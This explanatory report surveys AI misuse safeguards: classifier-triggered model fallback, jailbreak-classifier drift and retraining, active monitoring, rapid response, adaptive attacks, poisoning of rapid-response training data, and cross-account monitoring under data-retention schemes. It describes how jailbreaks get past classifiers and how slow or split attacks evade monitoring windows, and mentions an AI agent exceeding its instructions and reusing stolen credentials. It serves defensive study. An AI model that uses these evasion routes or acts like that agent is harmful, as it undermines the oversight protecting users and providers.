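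Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the current rules. Flagged hacking requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, since the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Companies that use the model through their own software have to set up automatic switching themselves.

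The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can lose access to the stronger model because of text somebody else wrote. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. The classifiers make more mistakes on hacking requests, and Anthropic doesn't charge for those blocked at that point.

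The loss of quality is small on average but large in some fields. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports results from the testing company Vals AI. With fallback to Opus 4.8, the system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals counted each of Fable's refusals as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have diverted at least 38% of these science questions to Opus, which answered that many correctly. On Vals' overall index, the same change lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

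On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the system completed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much fallback lowers performance. For a user with an ordinary question, a somewhat weaker answer is much better than none. A malicious user also gets an answer from the older model, unless that model's safeguards block the request, so fallback protects the public only if the older model is much less dangerous.

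### The safety margin

Fallback made it easier for Anthropic to adopt a wide safety margin, which means blocking some requests that are probably harmless. If an attacker makes a dangerous request look slightly more innocent, the classifier still blocks it. With a wider margin, attackers need a more convincing disguise, but the classifier also stops more ordinary users by mistake.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and a classifier added after the model's suspension in June flagged routine coding even more often. The company blocked almost everything in biology at first. It argued that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built something more precise.

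Anthropic also offers models with fewer restrictions to verified security professionals and life scientists. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it uses "account trust signals" to help reduce false positives, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The company doesn't say what these signals are, which makes them harder to fake. They are less reliable when someone uses a stolen key or resold access, because the account belongs to someone else.

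### The August 2026 biology revision

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. In the company's tests, it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To build it, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. People should now face far fewer interruptions when they ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

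Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. It didn't say what share of harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change, how many harmful requests it had tested, or whether jailbreaks had become more likely to succeed.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Only a test on harmful requests can show that. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for harmful requests. The new one would cause 1,500. Those could include all 100 harmful requests, with no loss of safety, or only 15, with the other 85 now reaching the stronger model. Retraining can make a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so fewer false alarms don't have to mean more misses.

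Anthropic's August announcement reported an 85% reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's announcement of the next version, describes the same improvement more narrowly, saying that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

According to the same announcement, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change, since Anthropic now lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. A block that was correct in June could therefore count as a false positive under the new rules.

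## Why do jailbreak classifiers go out of date, and can they be kept current?

A classifier learns from old examples, but the messages it judges keep changing, which researchers call drift. Attackers look for new exploits, partly because providers train their models to refuse the old ones. Ordinary users find new uses for chatbots, and some of their harmless messages may resemble attacks. The rules can also change, as they did when Anthropic began letting Fable search for software vulnerabilities.

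A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal, as Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. To discover the drop, the provider needs correct labels for recent messages, which people may take days or weeks to supply.

### A partly simulated record of 2023

To measure drift, Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023. Privacy restrictions kept them from using a provider's own traffic, which would have been a better source. The harmless prompts are WildChat messages that the team checked for hidden jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forum prompts collected by Shen and colleagues. The team relabelled that collection and threw out most of it, including many long role-play scenarios that worked for only one purpose.

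The other 3,000 jailbreaks have a simulated timeline. The team found 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on exploits, and extracted 76 exploits with their vote counts. Votes show how popular an exploit was with the site's visitors, but not how often anyone used it. The researchers therefore invented two types of user. Novices choose an exploit that is already well known, and experienced users choose one that is gaining attention. If v_i is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for exploit i, and g_i is the rate at which that number is growing, the probabilities are

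novice: v_i / (v_1 + … + v_m)

experienced user: g_i / (g_1 + … + g_m),

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that exploit A has 100 net votes and gains one a day, while exploit B has 25 and gains nine a day. A novice picks A 80% of the time, and an experienced user picks B 90% of the time. The simulation drew ten jailbreaks for each day, with an even chance that each came from a novice or an experienced user. In this example, A would make up 45% of the day's jailbreaks and B 55%. New exploits can therefore spread quickly while old favourites remain in use.

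The team dated each exploit to the day it received the most net votes, which they treated as the day it went viral. Nearly all the exploits lacked a payload, so the researchers gave each one its own harmful question from a pool of more than 3,900. If the exploits had shared a few common questions, a classifier could have done well by memorising them.

The exploits are real and their dates are roughly right, but the dataset can't show whether people made more attempts during 2023, because the simulation drew ten a day throughout.

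### A fixed classifier gets worse

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model, a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, as a classifier on the first month of data and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the end. Its confidence fell gradually, which suggests that the exploits changed a little at a time.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, and 5.5% of those is only 21 prompts. The simulated part also uses each of its 76 exploits about 40 times on average, so one popular exploit that the classifier missed could account for much of the rise.

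The low starting rate may also make the classifier look better than it is. The jailbreaks came from forums and a voting site, and the harmless prompts from ordinary chats, so a classifier could partly rely on differences between the sources. The team left out the harmless prompts from the forums because so many were for role-play or inventing fictional worlds, which doesn't represent normal use. But these are also the harmless prompts that most resemble jailbreaks.

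### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Having people label each week's messages to retrain the classifier would be far too expensive for a large chatbot, so Piet and colleagues tested self-training, which needs human labels only for the first month. Each week, the current classifier labels the new messages as harmless or hostile. The system treats those labels as correct, adds the messages to all the earlier data and trains a new classifier. That classifier then labels the following week's messages.

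The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed at two settings. The figures are averages for the whole test period, which is why the fixed classifier's 4.2% falls between the 0.2% and 5.5% above.

| Training | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

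At the stricter setting, self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, and training on human labels did no better. At the looser 1% setting, Meta's existing PromptGuard classifier missed 13.1% of jailbreaks.

Self-training works when each new version of an exploit resembles one the classifier already detects. The classifier labels the new version correctly, and training on that label helps it detect the next one. But when an exploit is completely new, the classifier labels it harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

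Self-training also works less well when the first classifier has less human-labeled data. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining. With retraining every two months, it missed 4.5%, which was no better than never retraining. Retraining on human labels instead kept the miss rate at 0.4% or less.

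Attempts to make retraining cheaper had mixed results. When the team retrained the classifier on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, slightly more than the classifier that was never retrained. A cheaper version, with most of the model frozen, also got worse when it learned from its own labels, but it did very well with human labels.

Live traffic would be a harder test because jailbreaks are much rarer there than in this dataset, where they make up about one in six prompts. On this dataset, if a classifier catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, only about 0.5% of the prompts it flags are harmless. In the invented example at the start, 100,000 of 100 million messages are jailbreak attempts. The same classifier would correctly flag 99,700 of them but also wrongly flag 99,900 harmless messages, so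 about half of its new "jailbreak" training examples would be mistakes. A provider could train only on the labels with the highest confidence scores, but that would leave out many of the unfamiliar attacks that retraining is meant to cover.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to catch exploits that look unlike anything in the training data. It tests whether a prompt, regardless of its wording, can get a model to comply with several kinds of forbidden request.

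The system first uses OpenAI's moderation software to select messages that received a harmful reply. A language model then separates the suspected exploit from the payload and replaces the payload with a placeholder. The system fills the placeholder with ten known harmful questions, one at a time, and sends each combination to a small test model. Each question covers a different type of harm, and the test model normally refuses them. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the exploit a jailbreak.

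Suppose a user sends a long message and gets a violent reply. The invented results below show what the system might find, depending on what the message contained.

| The message contained | Harmful replies out of ten | Types of harm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal exploit | 7 | 6 | Jailbreak |
| A story written for one request | 10 | 1 | Not a jailbreak |
| A forbidden question with no exploit | 1 | 1 | Not a jailbreak |

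The second row shows why the system counts types of harm instead of harmful replies. When a prompt is long or written for a single purpose, the test model often responds to the original story instead of the inserted question. All ten replies are then harmful in the same way, which doesn't show that the prompt would work for anything else.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, because the first step discards those that fail. The self-trained classifier missed only 0.2% of all attempts, so active monitoring is clearly worse on familiar jailbreaks.

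Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained classifier on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 79% from one method and 51% from the other, while the self-trained classifier caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring's accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months.

The system can't stop the first harmful reply, because that reply triggers the check. It looks for universal exploits and will usually miss narrow ones, which Anthropic says are common on its recent models. A calm, factual answer to a dangerous technical question might not look toxic enough to trigger the first step. An exploit could also work on the provider's chatbot but fail on the test model, in which case the system would clear it.

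The two methods can work together. Active monitoring caught three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained classifier had missed. When the researchers used it to relabel every message the classifier had judged harmless, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. In the example with 100 million messages, this would catch about 100 more attempts and raise about 100,000 more false alarms. The researchers suggest that a more practical use would be to show possible new attacks to human analysts, who could then add examples to the classifier's training data.

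### Can a provider notice drift without labels?

Active monitoring examines one prompt at a time. A provider can also look for changes in a whole stream of messages. Leong tested a simple method that compares a classifier's latest 100 scores with 100 scores from normal traffic. If F(s) is the share of messages that score s or less, the system calculates

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_normal(s)| over all scores s,

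and raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. It detected 86.8% of the changes in the main test, after about 40 messages on average.

These changes were far more drastic than most real drift, since the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, about nine out of ten samples of 100 messages contain no hostile message, so a new exploit would barely affect the scores. Ordinary variety in messages also causes false alarms, which rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic like that of a real service unless the provider reset the threshold using representative messages.

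Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, start with a stream of attacks and test whether any known method could have produced them. The system stores examples of each known method and records the protected model's internal activity on them. For a new prompt, it calculates p_k, roughly the share of stored examples from method k that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. A low p_k means that method k is a poor explanation. The system then averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts and keeps the result for the method that fits best:

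C = the smallest value, over all known methods k, of the average of −log p_k.

A high C means that no known method explains the prompts well. One high value could be chance, so the system raises an alarm only after three in a row. A switch from one known method to another should rarely cause an alarm, because one of the stored methods still fits.

The researchers tested the system with 11 attack methods, hiding one at a time. It detected the hidden method in 46% of cases, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that contained a single known method. In a separate test, they added the two versions to existing safeguards and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. This raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 47–50% with one safeguard, and from 30.4% to 37–40% with another.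 In calculating these gains, the researchers assumed that the stricter review always stops the harmful reply.

Qian and colleagues found that new methods were hardest to notice when they resembled known ones. Self-training copes with small changes but fails on large ones, so the two approaches could complement each other. However, these tests included only attacks. A provider would first have to separate attacks from ordinary messages, and an exploit that looks harmless might never reach the detector.

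### Rapid response from a few examples

When a provider finds a new exploit, it may have only one or two examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed generating more. A language model summarises how the observed jailbreak works, then writes variants aimed at other forbidden requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. They retrain the classifier on a mixture of these variants and harmless messages.

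They tested this on six attack strategies, one of which unfolds over several messages, and three models: GPT-4o and smaller models from Meta and Mistral. They measured how often new attacks worked after the system had observed one successful example of each strategy. Retraining the input classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% for versions that the researchers had altered, for example with a different encoding.

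Without the variants, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks. That fell to about 1.3% with up to 1,000 attempts to write variants per strategy. Refusals of harmless WildChat messages rose only slightly, although the researchers note that the classifier had also trained on WildChat, which probably helped. They also tried four other defences, including text filters written by a language model. The filters worked well on the same strategies but lost more of their effect on altered versions, probably because they depend on particular wording.

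These results assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has replied. Peng and colleagues also caution that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. The provider has time to repair the classifier if an attacker needs many conversations to do serious damage, but if a single answer is enough, the repair comes too late to protect the first victim.

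Providers have adopted the general approach. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025, it expected people to find new jailbreaks and said it would have to "rapidly iterate and improve" its systems. In an accompanying report, Anthropic mentions "a range of rapid response options", but the published summary doesn't specify how quickly they work.

### Updates in a live product

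*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safety classifier to other businesses, has updated that classifier since April 2026.

Staff first confirm that the classifier has a gap and collect at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write roughly 4,000 new ones, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless examples train the classifier not to treat a style or subject as dangerous in itself. The system then runs the current classifier on the new examples. It keeps every example that the classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence, and a smaller selection of the easy ones.

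A new classifier then trains from scratch on everything the system has kept from this and earlier rounds. It can be released only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat without losing more than five points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, combines the share of harmful messages the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If the classifier narrowly misses the standard, the system tries a second type of training. After two failures, staff take over.

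From April to June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues describe six of them in detail. Each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The process failed on one attack, which used a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

The updates fixed two problems. The original classifier caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, a subject its training hadn't covered, but after the update it caught 99%. With role-play prompts, it already caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. An outdated classifier can therefore block too much as well as too little, and a provider that measures only missed attacks won't notice when it blocks too much.

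Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard*, an earlier system that retrains when it detects unusual prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the system lost little performance on familiar prompts after its updates, with an F1 score of about 85. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on a new category of political misinformation, it scored 18.8, while Sangfor's updated classifier scored 99. The messages looked ordinary, so *AdaptiveGuard* didn't detect them as unusual and didn't retrain on them.

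Sangfor built the winning system and most of the tests, which may explain some of its lead. The comparison still shows a weakness in any method that looks only for strange messages. A more important limitation is that the 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff confirm a threat, and Ming and colleagues don't report how long each threat had gone unnoticed before then. Their system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

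### Attackers who adapt

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or change their prompts to get past it. Every attack they tested was a single message, and apart from the two automated methods, all the exploits were written by people in 2023. Their results therefore show that retraining can keep up with jailbreaks as they spread and change among ordinary users, but not that it can keep up with someone who studies the classifier and looks for gaps.

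Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested that harder case in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and human testers, adapting each attack to the defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

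The more recent *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that one adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time against an unprotected AI agent, 97.9% of the time against one protected by Meta's Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% of the time against one protected by a defence called SafeHarbor. The paper attributes these high success rates to the attacker learning from every refusal while the defence learns nothing.

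These experiments are harsher than most real attacks in some respects. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and tested defences that never changed. A live provider can ban an account after repeated failures and retrain the classifier while the attacker is still searching. Still, the results show that a low miss rate on old attacks is not evidence of safety against a determined attacker. The same caution applies to Peng and colleagues' 15-fold reduction, because that test did not adapt its altered attacks to the retrained classifier.

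One approach to keeping a classifier current is to train it continually on prompts from an evolving automated attacker, as *DARWIN* (2026) describes. Its classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts on nine standard tests, more than any other classifier in the comparison. That figure doesn't account for false alarms. Because the tests don't adapt, it is also better evidence of broad coverage than of resistance to a new attacker.

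More training examples also can't fix every weakness. If the key to a disguised reply is in the prompt, a classifier that receives only the reply won't learn to decode it. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with such attacks by using one classifier to evaluate the whole exchange.

### Attackers can also poison the training data

Retraining on live messages gives attackers some influence over what the classifier learns. Piet and colleagues found that self-training didn't corrupt their classifier, because the exploits changed slowly enough for it to label them correctly. But that result only covers accidental mistakes, since nobody in their data was trying to teach the classifier something false.

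Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker who tampered with about 1% of the training examples in a rapid-response system could make the classifier block chosen types of harmless message or miss most attacks of a chosen kind. They write that Anthropic's stricter safeguards use the rapid-response framework, but they tested publicly available classifiers, not Anthropic's live system.

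Defences helped but did not remove the risk. A filter that checked the observed jailbreaks before the system generated variants missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. When a model trained to resist prompt injection wrote the variants, it stopped the one poisoning attack the team tried on it, but Huang and colleagues expect that a more persistent attacker could get past that too. They conclude that there is a trade-off between adapting quickly and resisting tampering.

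Ming and colleagues could have let Sangfor's system start a new round of training automatically, but they accept a delay so that a person can confirm each threat first, partly to make the process harder to poison. This check takes most of the two hours of staff time per update. It protects the classifier only if staff can recognise a poisoned example, which may be difficult because the poisoned prompts in Huang and colleagues' tests still worked as real jailbreaks.

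## How is misuse found that no single message reveals?

Even an up-to-date classifier can miss an attack if every message in it looks harmless. Some attackers in the Cisco Talos logs split up their projects for this reason. Offline monitoring can find such attacks and stop a long project early, but only if the provider stores conversations for a while and compares them.

### Five ordinary requests

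Suppose that one person controls three accounts and sends these invented requests over three weeks:

| Day | Account | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | List the people named on a company's public staff page |
| 4 | A | Explain how companies handle changes to employees' bank details |
| 9 | B | Rewrite a notice in the style of a personnel department |
| 15 | B | Build a simple web page with a login form |
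| 22 | C | Explain how companies train staff to recognise fake emails |

Together, the requests could be preparation for stealing employees' passwords and redirecting their pay, or they could come from a trainer planning a security drill.

A message-level classifier checks each request separately, and no single request here justifies a flag. An account-level system can combine the two requests from account A, or the two from account B. A cross-account system can combine all five, but only if something links the accounts.

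To put rough numbers on the difference, suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning this kind of fraud, and that each request is five times as common among those users as among everyone else. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds of fraud after n of them are

5^n / 99,999.

| System | Requests combined | Chance that the user is planning fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Message-level | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
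| Account-level | 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Cross-account | 5 | 1 in 33 |

An investigator would have to check about 33 such users to find one fraudster, instead of 20,000. That makes an investigation practical, but a provider that banned all 33 automatically would wrongly ban 32 of them. The real odds would probably be worse, because the requests aren't independent. Anyone planning a security drill is likely to send several of them.

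Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats a similar example from an interview with Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

### From stored conversations to an investigation

Nobody can read millions of stored conversations, so providers use language models to condense them. Anthropic described one early system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarised each conversation and left out private details. Software then grouped summaries with similar meanings, and a model gave each group a title and sorted the groups into broader categories. To protect individuals, Clio hid groups with too few users or conversations.

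Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the network because the coordinated activity broke its rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also helped check the classifiers by finding harmful translation requests they had missed and harmless conversations they had flagged, such as job seekers' questions about their CVs.

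Grouping by topic works best when many conversations are alike, so it is less suited to detecting one person who makes five requests on five different topics. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, a method closer to the account-level system in the example. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic uses this method to monitor Claude's control of computers and possible hacking. It depends on the first summaries keeping the right details. If the summary for day 15 says only "web design", the later analysis loses a clue.

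Providers then decide which cases people should examine. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff compare unusual activity, such as a sudden spike in an account's use, with normal patterns, and check it against outside reports and what they find on hacker forums. Providers say little about how they rank cases. A sensible ranking would consider the possible harm as well as the chance that a case is real, since a 3% chance of a weapons project may deserve attention before a 60% chance of spam.

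OpenAI also combines automated tools with human review, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, and this monitoring still covers users who opt out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for companies that use its models through their own software, but approved customers can have the content of their requests excluded. Google's rules for developers who use Gemini have provided for 55 days of storage to detect abuse, with human review of flagged material.

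If investigators confirm misuse, the provider can warn the user, restrict the account, ban it or, as Anthropic has done, share its findings with authorities and other companies. Anthropic bases its warnings to business customers on the amount of prohibited activity across their whole account, so a business can be warned because of what its own users do. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold, including members whose individual accounts are in good standing.

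### Signals that providers have disclosed

Providers publish only a few of the signals they use, since a full list would help attackers avoid them. One published signal is repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker resubmits the same request with small changes, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this as an example of an attack visible only across many requests. A classifier may block most of the versions, but without a record of them, the provider can't tell that they came from one attacker.

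OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or disguise threats as routine research. It doesn't say how many refusals lead to a review.

Other signals link accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that accounts it attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The accounts were collecting Claude's answers to train another model. None of these signals proves much alone, since colleagues may share a company card and thousands of strangers may copy the same prompt from a website. But accounts that match in several ways are much more likely to be working together.

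Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time. To catch the misuse, the provider has to notice that the requests differ from what the key's legitimate owner normally does, so it needs a record of normal use.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

Many business customers used to have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider didn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Safety classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, but little remained for offline monitoring. The chikungunya case showed the risk, since the platform those researchers used had this kind of arrangement.

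When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began to require that conversations be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to later versions of Fable and to Mythos, the less restricted version available only to approved partners. Little changed for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic says the rule is meant to help it study jailbreaks and detect campaigns such as espionage and extortion, which may be recognisable only across many requests. In June, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that retention "allows us to research and mitigate jailbreaks", but that it carried real costs with customers. To repair a safeguard, staff need to know which prompt got past it and what the model replied. Without a stored copy, they may have to wait for somebody to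 report the exploit.

By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

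These limits didn't satisfy many banks, hospitals and law firms. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, adding another company that holds sensitive data can require a business to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some businesses must also follow strict rules on who may read legal advice or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had expected resistance, writing in a risk report quoted by Channel Insider that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

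Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period" without showing why that period should be 30 days. In the example above, a 30-day window would contain all five requests, while a seven-day window would never contain more than two. But if an attacker waited ten days between requests, the five would span 40 days, and a 30-day window would miss at least one. Longer storage makes slow attacks easier to detect but increases the amount of private data that a leak or a dishonest employee could expose.

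### Monitoring data that stays with the customer

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor conversations without letting its staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as an alternative to Anthropic's policy of requiring data logs. Automated checks compare related interactions that the customer stores on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the data on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

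When the checks find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the conversation. It can use these to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share evidence in an appeal. This protects confidential material, but OpenAI may have to act on an alert that none of its staff can check, and a wrongly accused customer may have to reveal private conversations to prove the alert wrong.

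Two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The company opened its public beta to eligible customers on November 23, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

EFS stores prompts and replies in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They can also flag an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) illustrates the need for this with an operation in Anthropic's September report. The operation targeted about 50 organisations, and an AI agent delegated tasks to other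 agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

When EFS flags a risk, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team retrieves the case, reads the relevant transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment.

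| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Monitoring across sessions | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's older zero retention | Not stored, unless flagged | Very little | Anthropic, if it keeps them |
| EFS | Customer's cloud account | Yes | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | Yes | Customer's staff |

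Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and lose some features. Anthropic's service for processing requests in large batches doesn't accept new work under EFS, and its hosted agents don't run. Some other features, such as running code on Anthropic's servers, still work but store data outside EFS. A customer could therefore wrongly believe that all its data stays in its own cloud.

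Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. Classifiers and enforcement still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. The arrangement still left a gap, because Anthropic had said that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was not enough against the most sophisticated misuse.

### What remains uncertain about EFS

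The weakest point may be the person who receives the alert. A bank has every reason to investigate if a thief is using its key, but if the customer is the attacker, or the attacker works on the customer's security team, the alert warns the attacker. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude many front companies, and its live classifiers still work. Pogorelec and Abdullahi don't explain what Anthropic does if a customer ignores a Safety Case or reports that a real attack was harmless.

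Even honest customers need people to handle the alerts, and a smaller business without a large bank's round-the-clock security team may not open one until Monday. In its September analysis, Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders couldn't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape it.

It is also unclear how well EFS can link activity across different customers. The French-speaking hacker described earlier rotated between keys stolen from several owners. If each owner's records stay in a separate cloud account, each company might have records of only a small part of the campaign. Anthropic says detection has to work across accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the automated systems can compare records from different companies.

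In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about either company's system. Neither company's announcement gives a false positive or false negative rate. The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement helped design EFS, and they praise its control over data, not how many attacks it catches.

Automated monitoring raises a privacy objection even when no employee reads anything. Software still analyses conversations that users may consider private, and a provider could later set it to look for something other than weapons or hacking. Encryption keys control who can open the data, but not what an authorised program searches for. Anthropic's published categories and the customer's own audit logs offer some protection. Individuals have less protection because neither zero retention nor EFS is available on personal plans.

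Security researchers worry about being wrongly flagged, since a month of honest testing can look much like a month of preparation for an attack. Reviewing more context may hurt them by gathering their suspicious requests in one place, but it may also help them if it includes the contract that authorised the work. OpenAI argues that broader context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. That is plausible, but a comparison of wrongful flags with and without the extra context would be better evidence.

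### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published figures on its bans and appeals every six months, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The last two columns in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
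| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase. The figures are a poor measure of jailbreaking, because they also count bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. One person can also lose many accounts, like the propagandist in Bangladesh who used 29.

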